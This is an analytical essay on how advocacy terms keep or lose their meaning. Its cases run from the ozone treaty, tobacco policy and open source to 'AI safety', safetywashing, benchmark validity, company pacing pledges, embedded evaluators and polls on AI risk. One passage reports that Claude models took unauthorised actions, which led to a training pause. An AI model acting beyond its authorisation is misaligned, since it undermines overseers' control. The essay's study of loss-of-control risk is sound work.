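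As with the fair trade minimum price, the rule weakened without anyone changing its text. Scientists noticed because emissions of one feedstock were far higher than the official leakage rate could explain. Governments haven't closed the gap, and in November 2025 they postponed a decision on feedstocks, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* describes a study in which the projected date for these gases to return to 1980 levels had slipped by 17 years since 2006.

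A list of banned chemicals can also omit harmful ones. The treaty doesn't cover dichloromethane, an industrial solvent that depletes ozone. *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* estimated that if dichloromethane emissions stayed at their 2019 level, Antarctic ozone would recover about five years later than it would with none.

Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. In November 2026 governments discussed building monitoring stations in regions that have few, particularly in the global South, but couldn't agree on how to run them.

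### Keeping tobacco companies out of health policy

In January 1954, American cigarette companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to fund research on smoking and to cooperate with public health authorities. Internal documents released in lawsuits in the 1990s showed that the companies had used the research to prolong doubt about whether smoking caused cancer. In 2000, an expert committee found that they had also worked for years to undermine the World Health Organization (WHO), sometimes through consultants who hid who employed them.

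The tobacco control movement had learned to distrust the industry's offers of cooperation, and it built that distrust into the WHO's tobacco treaty, which took effect in 2005 and now has more than 180 members. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their health policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Under guidelines from 2008, officials should meet companies only when necessary to regulate them, and in public where possible. They should also refuse partnerships and gifts, and keep people with interests in the industry off the bodies that make health policy.

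Unlike the Tennessee Valley Authority, which brought potential opponents in, Article 5.3 is meant to keep them out from the start. It faced a hard test in 2017, when Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation used the movement's vocabulary and was led by one of its best-known figures, Derek Yach, a former WHO official who had helped develop the WHO's tobacco treaty. Yach argued that the movement was neglecting smokers who might switch to safer products. The WHO cited Article 5.3 and told governments not to work with the foundation, and the deans of many North American public health schools announced that they wouldn't take its money.

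Governments have complied much less well at home. In 2017 Gary Fooks and colleagues found that the treaty's members had taken only limited and uneven action to carry out the article. Campaigners publish a Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, which scores countries on practices such as meeting tobacco companies unnecessarily and accepting their help with drafting laws. In the 2023 edition, more countries had got worse than had improved. The campaigners want stricter rules, but the index's questions are specific enough for a government to dispute the answers.

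The treaty has no penalty for a minister who has dinner with cigarette company executives, and outsiders may never find out. The rule also makes little sense where the state owns the tobacco industry. China's tobacco monopoly makes more than 40 per cent of the world's cigarettes, and the government agency that supervises it has helped coordinate China's work on the treaty.

There is little evidence that the article reduces smoking. The WHO estimates that about a third of adults used tobacco in 2000 and about a fifth in 2022, but smoking was already declining in many countries. Steven Hoffman and colleagues compared cigarette consumption before and after governments adopted the treaty in 2003, and reported in the *BMJ* in 2019 that the global decline had not sped up. A study of 126 countries found that smoking fell further where governments had fully adopted more of the treaty's main measures,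 such as high taxes and advertising bans. Keeping the industry away from legislators presumably makes those measures easier to pass, but neither study tested that.

Exclusion also has drawbacks. Some researchers object that it shuts out evidence about less harmful products, such as e-cigarettes. At the treaty's conferences in Moscow in 2014 and Delhi in 2016, delegates closed meetings to the public and the press to keep lobbyists from listening. This also kept journalists from checking what the delegates were doing.

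### Free software and open source

The programmer Richard Stallman launched the free software movement in 1983. He called software "free" if users may run it for any purpose, study and change it, and share both the original and their changed version. He argued that if users can't do these things, the program's owner has unjust power over them, so nobody should distribute software on those terms.

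In early 1998 the browser company Netscape announced that it would publish its source code, the human-readable form of a program. Some of Stallman's allies saw a chance to win over business, but executives took "free" to mean "costs nothing" and disliked being lectured. At a meeting in California, Christine Peterson proposed the name "open source". She had co-founded an institute with Eric Drexler that promoted his version of nanotechnology, so she had some experience of how a term's meaning can change. Bruce Perens and Eric Raymond then set up the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which argued for the idea on practical grounds, saying that code many people can inspect would be cheaper and more reliable.

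Stallman objected that "open source is a development methodology; free software is a social movement." He was right that the belief that users deserve freedom had been lost. A firm can call its software open source without holding that belief, and most firms that use the term also sell software that denies users freedom.

The licence conditions survived almost intact. The OSI adopted a written definition with ten criteria, based on rules Perens had drafted for a free operating system. A licence must let anyone modify and redistribute the code, and it can't discriminate against any person, group or field of use. Nearly every licence that meets this definition also meets Stallman's. A person can check whether a program qualifies by reading its licence, which takes a few minutes.

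The Open Source Initiative failed to get a trademark on "open source", so it can't sue people who misuse the term and has had to rely on programmers to care about its meaning. In 2021 Elastic, which makes search software, switched to licences that stopped cloud companies from selling its product as a service, while describing itself as doubling down on openness. Amazon and others developed a rival from the last open version, which they could do because an open-source licence can't be withdrawn from code that is already public. In 2024 Elastic added an approved licence and announced that it was open source again. Courts have occasionally helped too. In 2022 an American appeals court let stand a ruling that it was false advertising to call a program open source when its licence restricted commercial use.

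The open-source definition still rules out what it did in 1998, but far fewer users have the freedom Stallman wanted for them than the spread of open-source code would suggest. Billions of phones run on the open-source Linux kernel, but many manufacturers lock them so that owners can't install a modified version. Other people use software that runs on a company's servers and never see a licence.

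### AI models called open source

An AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers it acquires in training. People who have the weights can run and adjust the model, but they can't see how its developer made it. In July 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and called it open source. Its licence prohibited a list of uses and required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission. Either condition would disqualify ordinary software as open source.

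The Open Source Initiative didn't publish a definition of open-source AI until October 2024. It requires developers to release the weights and code under open terms and to describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, met the definition, but Llama 2 did not.

The definition doesn't require developers to release the training data. The OSI argued that some data, such as medical records, can't legally be shared, and that a stricter rule would limit the term to a few small models. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, replied that the definition was too weak and eroded the meaning of "open source". If the data determines a model's behaviour, someone who can't obtain it can't fully study or rebuild the model. Meta also rejected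 the definition, but because it considered it too strict.

The European Union's AI Act has since given firms a legal reason to want the label, by exempting open-source models from some documentation duties unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines deny the exemption to models whose licences set conditions based on the number of users, a stricter standard than Meta's use of the term. But the Act requires only a summary of the training data, so it is more lenient than the OSI. Many developers now call their models "open-weight", which describes only what they have released.

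### Four protective features

Four features seem to have helped: a test that outsiders can apply, a body entitled to define the term, consequences for false claims, and independence from the people the rule restricts. The table includes sustainable development, which lost much of its content, for contrast.

| | Test for outsiders | Body that defines the term | Cost of false claims | Independence |
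|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ozone treaty** | Strong: air measurements | Member governments | Exposure, trade limits, national law | Partial: industry experts advise |
| **Tobacco, Article 5.3** | Weak: many contacts are private | Member governments | Bad publicity | Strong, except where states own the industry |
| **Open-source software** | Strong: read the licence | OSI, by custom | Rival versions, occasional lawsuits | Partial: technology firms help fund OSI |
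| **Open-source AI** | Partial: training is hidden | Disputed | Low, but rising in the EU | Partial |
| **Users' freedom as an ethical demand** | None for motives | Free Software Foundation | None | Strong |
| **Sustainable development** | None in the 1987 definition | None that binds | None | None: governments judge themselves |

In the penalty model of greenwashing, a test raises the chance of getting caught, but tests and penalties each do little without the other. The Sustainable Development Goals, for example, have a test but almost no penalty for failing it.

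Independence from industry seems less essential than activists might expect. Engineers from chemical and refrigeration companies have sat on the ozone treaty's technical panels for decades, and their knowledge of substitutes helped governments set early deadlines. Governments could safely listen to them because scientists could check the results in the atmosphere. Tobacco control has no comparable check on what officials and companies say to each other in private, so there is good reason to limit their contact. Independence also did not keep Stallman's ethical argument for free software in circulation. His foundation kept its principles, but most of the industry used the term "open source" instead.

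The surviving bans on irradiation, sewage sludge and genetic engineering in American organic farming fit the pattern, since inspectors can check them and the government controls the definition. But a table with six rows is weak evidence, particularly when the same person chooses the cases and fills in the cells.

### Whether these were easier problems

A sceptic could argue that firms accept a precise, enforceable rule when it is cheap to obey, and fight for vague wording when it isn't. The four features would then be a sign that the problem was easy, and copying them would do little for a movement with a harder problem.

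The ozone case strongly supports this. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and even for DuPont, the largest, CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of sales. Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the American government expected the Montreal Protocol to cost the country about $21 billion and bring more than $3 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change also had numerical targets and deadlines, but meeting them would have meant burning less coal and oil. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was far from meeting its target.

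Methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages ozone, allows a fairer comparison because the same treaty covers it. American strawberry and tomato growers had no cheap replacement. When the ban took effect in industrialised countries in 2005, the other governments let the United States keep using more than a third of its 1991 amount. The treaty's institutions had not changed, so the difference was probably the cost. The exemptions shrank almost to nothing over the following decade or so, which suggests that the harder problem delayed the phase-out but did not stop it.

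Cheap substitutes for CFCs were also partly a result of the rules, so a government that waited for them before regulating might have waited a long time. DuPont stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 because they would cost more than CFCs and nobody would have a reason to buy them. It resumed the search when regulation looked likely.

In software, the part of the idea that suited business survived. Companies save money by sharing code they would otherwise each have to write, while Stallman's full demand would have ended the sale of proprietary software. Yet Elastic found the licence conditions expensive and still couldn't call its software open source without them. Openness costs an AI developer more, since a detailed account of its training data may help competitors and invite copyright suits, and the term "open source" is in the most trouble in AI. But the AI definition arrived more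 than a year after Meta had begun using the term, whereas the software definition appeared in the same year as the name, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble comes from the higher cost and how much from the late definition.

Tobacco control is the strongest example of an idea keeping its meaning despite powerful opposition. The industry was rich, its customers were addicted, and no substitute product would have ended the conflict. The idea that the industry has no place in health policy still kept its meaning, though governments follow it least where they own the tobacco companies. On balance, the cost of compliance seems to decide much of what firms and governments do, while a precise definition mostly decides whether they can use a movement's words without meeting its demands.

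### Victories that last

An idea can remain undiluted and still be removed from law. In 2022 New Zealand passed a lifetime ban on tobacco sales to anyone born after 2008. The ban had not been diluted when a new coalition government repealed it in early 2024, before it had taken effect.

Bert Useem and Jack Goldstone, whose earlier reanalysis of Gamson's data gave national crises more weight than tactics, distinguish victory over an immediate target from lasting success in *The Paradox of Victory* (2022). The target might be a parliament or a university president, but lasting success requires a shift among all the groups with an interest in the matter. They compared two similar student campaigns about race at American universities. One built a broad coalition, and its changes lasted. The other won its demands quickly, but opponents beyond the university reacted so strongly that the consequences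 were mostly bad for the students' cause. Two campaigns are limited evidence, and it is easier to judge whether a coalition was broad enough once the outcome is known.

The distinction does fit the ozone treaty. In 1995 Tom DeLay, a leading House Republican, introduced a bill to repeal the American phase-out of CFCs, but it never passed. By then the large chemical companies had invested heavily in substitutes and would have lost money if CFCs had come back.

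## How AI companies and governments have adopted the language of AI safety

The term "AI safety" has been in use for more than a decade without an agreed definition, and no organisation has the authority to set one. "Open source", by contrast, had a written definition in the year it was coined.

The people most worried that AI could cause human extinction were the first to blur the term "AI safety". The AI researcher David Krueger, a long-standing member of this group, recounts in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that it adopted the term around 2015. In Krueger's view, the aim was to gain legitimacy by including more ordinary problems, such as self-driving cars that crash. This partly succeeded, but the term lost its meaning, and members of the group popularised "AI existential safety" to recover it. When Krueger became a research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute,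 a fellow director identified as an AI safety researcher and not as an "AI existential safety" researcher.

### The case for the broad meaning

The narrower meaning of AI safety isn't necessarily the better one. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition includes work on biased hiring software as well as work on extinction. It excludes some research, such as work on who may legitimately hold power over AI or how to compensate people AI has already harmed.

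They argue that the same research often serves both purposes. For example, a chatbot can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. They also argue that a field will prevent more harm if it ranks all projects by how much harm they would prevent, instead of excluding some in advance. If preventing extinction deserves priority, it will rank first, though they suspect that it won't. Finally, they warn that a company can talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules on the harm its products do now.

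The argument about ranking depends on people being able to compare the projects fairly. A funder can count the applicants a biased program rejected, but has no such figure for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. If funders prefer results they can count, work on extinction could lose funding without anyone judging it less important. The broad meaning also makes the term easier to claim, because a company that only filters insults out of its chatbot's answers can truthfully say it works on AI safety.

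### Safetywashing

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, predicted that people would exaggerate how much their projects helped alignment, because they would have more reason to do so as the field attracted more money and attention. Scholl proposed calling this "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing. The term now covers any work or policy that is presented as progress on AI safety but does little to reduce the risk in question.

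Scholl's example was a start-up that planned to train AI to operate every software interface in the world, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but had seen only the company's website. The origin of Scholl's term, like that of "greenwashing", is uncertain, since a commenter remembered AI ethics researchers using it in 2018.

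Safetywashing doesn't require an intent to deceive. Another commenter had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, and came to think that the work only looked like a contribution to safety. Most of the people this commenter met in AI policy seemed to be making a similar mistake, justifying their work by indirect benefits such as gaining influence for later.

One proposed remedy was a questionnaire on which researchers would explain how their paper reduces the risk of extinction. A sceptic predicted that researchers would treat it as a formality, because a sufficiently abstract explanation can make almost any AI paper sound relevant. A defender replied that a written explanation at least gives critics something specific to attack.

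### What safety benchmarks measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score AI models. If a company's new model scores higher on a safety benchmark, the company can advertise it as safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how many of these benchmarks measured general ability rather than safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's 12 scores into one ability score, using the weighted average on which the models differed most. This score captured about 71 per cent of the variation between models. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model. For each benchmark, the researchers ranked the models by ability and by safety score, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.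 A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| **QuALITY** | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| **ETHICS** | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| **TruthfulQA** | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| **MT-Bench** | Conversation that people would prefer | 0.79 |
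| **Discrim-Eval** | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| **Human Jailbreaks** | Resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| **Sycophancy** | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| **WMDP, biology** | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that ordinary tests of ability had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. By that standard, QuALITY, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench also measured ability. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with ability, so a developer could raise its "safety" scores just by training a bigger model. But bigger models also scored worse on sycophancy and contained more knowledge about weapons.

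The choice of formula can produce the same confusion. Suppose that model A answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and always gives its confidence as 80 per cent, while model B answers 60 per cent correctly and gives its confidence as 60 per cent. Model B's stated confidence is exactly right and model A's is wrong by ten percentage points. A common measure called the Brier score, on which lower is better, adds the square of this error to a second term that depends on accuracy:

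- Model A: (0.8 − 0.9)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10
- Model B: (0.6 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

Model A gets the better score because it answers more questions correctly, although its confidence is less reliable. Across the chat models, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96. When Ren and colleagues measured only the error in confidence, the correlation fell to 0.20.

A benchmark can measure something important even if its scores correlate highly with capabilities. More capable models may really be more truthful, which would benefit users. But that improvement would have come without any safety research, just as the hotel in Fiji would have saved money on laundry whatever its notice said about the planet.

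Ren and colleagues proposed limiting the term "AI safety" to research goals that are measurably distinct from general ability. Outsiders could then test whether research qualifies. The resulting field would be strange, because most bias benchmarks pass this test while benchmarks for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors fail it, even though such supervision is central to keeping control of advanced AI. The supervision benchmarks may simply be bad, as their paper partly acknowledges.

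Those results describe models that are now more than two years old. Later studies have found a different problem: safety benchmarks disagree with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) grouped 56 benchmarks by what they were supposed to measure. Benchmarks for the same ability ranked models similarly, but benchmarks for the same aspect of safety often did not.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that three benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) ranked the same 18 models differently. In a sample of only seven models, those that did well on one benchmark seemed to do badly on another (a correlation of −0.64), but the relationship vanished when all 18 were included (0.02). A company that reports one favourable safety score from a handful of models therefore gives very little information.

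*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed specifically at safety made agents considerably less vulnerable than general improvements in ability would have. This suggests that safety work can have effects of its own, even if the available scores are a poor guide to their size.

### Why safety is harder to check than emissions

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate by the same amount whichever company emits it, so the NewClimate Institute could add up companies' climate commitments and show how far they fell short of "net zero". Emissions estimates have gaps and companies dispute them, but everyone agrees on what to estimate.

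There is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system. Such a catastrophe has never happened, so there are no accident rates to compare, and a careless company might avoid one for years by luck. It is even debatable whether AI systems are becoming safer. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 could count as less safe than GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, because GPT-2 couldn't help anyone design a weapon.

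Because it is hard to tell how safe an AI is, a company that exaggerates its AI's safety runs little risk of being proved wrong. In the incentive model of greenwashing, this makes a false claim more likely to benefit the company. The same uncertainty can also hurt honest researchers. If they find the arguments about extinction weak and work on present-day harms instead, people who disagree with them about which risks matter may accuse them of safetywashing.

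Outsiders can more easily check whether a company kept a promise when the promise is specific. In 2023 leading American AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures, and the average was 53 per cent. Scale AI, for example, got credit for helping to create a benchmark on weapons knowledge but none for reporting safety evaluations, because it tested other developers' models and there was no evidence that it had tested its own product, Donovan. A company could also score low because it had done the work but not disclosed it.

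The sacrifices a company makes for safety are further evidence, since a company that only wants a better image has little reason to give up much. But a company can spend a lot on safety without achieving anything, so sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than of results.

### Summits and institutes

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned problems of control. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at about the same time.

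Deepak P. (2024) objected in *AI Safety* that governments and technology companies had bypassed years of academic work on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI in favour of "safety". Under the new term, a company didn't have to explain its system's decisions, so software that discriminated in ways nobody could see might pass as safe. Deepak P. thought "AI safety" was too narrow, whereas people worried about extinction thought it had become too broad.

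The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, dropped "safety" from its title and called for AI that was "safe, innovative and inclusive". But 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, promising not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. The companies would set the thresholds themselves, which is a serious weakness, but the promise still ruled out more than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

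France called its summit in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Britain, by contrast, objected that the statement did too little on global governance and national security. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where "safe and trusted AI" was one of seven themes.

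The British and American institutes also changed their names in 2025, but their work changed by different amounts. In February the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and chemical weapons, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to study how people might lose control of AI, and in July it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. Despite the new name, its work moved closer to what the people who coined "existential safety" had wanted.

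In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its work changed along with its name. It continued to test models for dangerous abilities, but now had instructions to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. The risk of a system escaping human control may not be demonstrable until somebody has built a system that could do so. The center also had to assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

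Krueger attributes some of this renaming to American politics, where the Trump administration and technology interests had linked "AI safety" with "wokeness" in order to dismiss it. If so, the British government may have protected the work by dropping the word "safety". Washington's vocabulary has since changed again. In 2026 the White House issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Anthropic, recommends that AI companies give outside evaluators access.

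### The delayed training run

The AI company Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy included a promise to halt work on new models if they outpaced the company's safety measures, the kind of rule that ideas about AI risk seem to require. Anthropic weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The Next Web, in a critical timeline, reports that the company did so to keep pace with competitors.

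Companies did slow some work that summer. In August, OpenAI paused part of its model development after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic, which had insisted a few days earlier that it had no need to slow down, then disclosed that it had paused some training after its Claude models took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and that the reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called these pauses a good first step, but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

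In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

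The delay looks in some ways like a real sacrifice. Six weeks matters because Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff also moved from improving capabilities to projects including alignment. But investors don't seem to have minded. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. This is weak evidence, but shareholders would have been more likely to sell if they had expected the company to lose its lead.

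The delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer pause. The group estimates that the delay of 42 days or more will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate also leaves out any benefit from better security and alignment, which was the stated purpose of the delay.

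At the same time, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This measure is less conspicuous but may matter more. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the paper estimates that 60 days would delay superintelligence by about four months. In September, Amodei had written that an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

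Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Anthropic has offered to slow down to 85. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He openly disagrees with the demand for a pause and doesn't dilute it by using its name for something weaker.

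By the before-and-after test, Anthropic's written promise rules out less than it did in 2023, but in November the company did roughly what the old promise required. As with the thirty schools that cooked fresh lunches under a contract that allowed reheated ones, no rule obliges the company to do so again. Amodei's announcement also gave the month when training would start, but set no standard that the company's security and alignment would have to meet first.

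Outsiders can't easily confirm even the delay. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader asked whether there was any way to tell if it was safetywashing. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be moving to the next stage of work, as it would have anyway. Another reader expected an employee to expose a fake pause.

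### Outside evaluators

People with access to the company could answer that reader's question. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

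OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The limit on scope may matter more than the redactions, because readers can see when a passage is blacked out, but an evaluator whose agreement covers only a company's monitoring software may never learn about a problem in its training data.

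The presence of METR's staff at Anthropic is the clearest case in which companies' talk of safety has gained substance. Previously, a company could claim independent testing after giving outsiders brief access to a finished model. METR's staff can now compare what Anthropic says with what it does. That raises the chance of exposing a false claim, though it doesn't measure safety.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But those examiners work for a government that can punish the bank, and the bank can't send them away. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily, and METR can publish its findings but can't stop the company from releasing a model. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei called for a slower race while his own company, Anthropic, was winning it.

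Amodei has proposed a law that would require every leading AI company to give evaluators this kind of access and would let the government block dangerous models. If Congress passed it, companies could no longer refuse evaluators, but they would still have strong reasons to lobby over who qualifies as one, as large food companies did over what qualifies as organic.

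## What the public has taken from warnings about AI risk

In late 2025, 71 per cent of Americans told pollsters that the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, but the harm that worried most of them was job loss. AI risk ideas are more specific than that. They consist of four claims:

1. AI may come to exceed human control.
2. The result could be human extinction or a permanent loss of human power.
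3. Nobody knows a reliable way to prevent this.
4. AI developers should therefore face limits on what they build.

People can accept one of these claims without the others. A translator who wants AI companies to slow down because she is losing clients agrees with the conclusion of the fourth claim, but for a different reason. She might be satisfied if Congress offered her retraining instead, but retraining would do nothing about the danger described in the first two claims.

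### Loss of control

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, taken from 24 to 28 September 2026, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave this answer (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

Hardly anyone would tell a pollster that human control of AI doesn't matter, since "human control" can mean that a doctor may overrule a diagnostic program or that an officer must approve a drone strike. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked adults a harder question, whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned about people, and 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous agents.

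Some people also get their version of the claim from films. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". The robots in the film are hostile, whereas researchers mostly worry about a very capable system pursuing a goal its makers didn't intend, which requires no hostility. A friendly chatbot is therefore reassuring to somebody who fears hostile robots, but it shouldn't ease the worry that researchers have.

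### Extinction

Poll results on the second claim vary widely. The table includes surveys by YouGov, by Quinnipiac and for the magazine The Argument, as well as one that Anthropic (2026) commissioned from YouGov. The figures for The Argument come from its *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
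| **YouGov, April 2023** | More than 20,000 US adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| **Anthropic, November–December 2025** | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Worry about AI "going rogue" | Between 25% and 50% worried |
| **The Argument, May–June 2026** | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to cause extinction | 27% said likely |
| **Quinnipiac, September 2026** | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

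Anthropic did not publish the exact share of people concerned about rogue AI, but it must lie between a quarter and a half. Anthropic reported that at least a quarter of people had some concern about each of the 20 harms it listed, and rogue AI was among the 17 that most people were "not worried" about.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent can truthfully call it unlikely and also be very concerned about it, which helps explain the gap between 27 and 73 per cent. The question about concern better matches the core idea that AI *could* cause extinction. But people can easily say they are "concerned" without much conviction, particularly in a poll entirely about AI.

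Very few people treat extinction as an urgent political issue. In The Argument's poll, 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, while 25 per cent thought extinction was likely but left AI off that list. By subtraction, about 2 per cent thought extinction was likely and put AI in their top two. The headline's claim that the other 25 per cent "don't care" is too strong, since voters may care about extinction but rank more immediate problems, such as paying rent, above it.

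Extinction also ranks low when people compare it with other harms from AI. The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries in 2025. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, extinction came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. In Anthropic's survey, 64 per cent worried about job loss, 56 per cent about people losing the ability to think for themselves, and 52 per cent about misinformation. Respondents also mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than rogue AI.

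Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in what the public fears, but the survey's method doesn't obviously favour job loss. Respondents could flag as many harms as they liked, and anyone who rated a harm 2 or more on a five-point scale of worry counted as worried. Even by that lenient standard, fewer than half of respondents were worried about rogue AI. The survey took place before the AI incidents of summer 2026, so the figure may be higher now.

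Fear of AI can spread widely even if little of it is fear of extinction. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (October 2026) reported a Chapman University survey in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change.

### The lack of a remedy

The third claim seems to have spread least, although pollsters have hardly asked about it. Specialists do make it in public. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that a departing colleague's warning was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

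The public's favourite policies depend on there being a way to make AI safe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91 per cent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86 per cent would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. A safety standard for lifts works because engineers know how to build a lift that won't fall. If nobody knows how to keep control of an AI system that is more capable than people, every such system would fail a standard that tested for control, and the standard would amount to a ban. Any standard that companies could pass would have to test for something else.

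Some of the 86 per cent may understand this and want the ban. But when Quinnipiac offered the option of stopping the development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, only 30 per cent chose it.

A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74 per cent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but distrusting them isn't the same as believing the third claim. Someone who thinks these executives are reckless may conclude that better ones would solve the problem, but if the third claim is right, careful executives wouldn't know how to solve it either.

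### Slowing down

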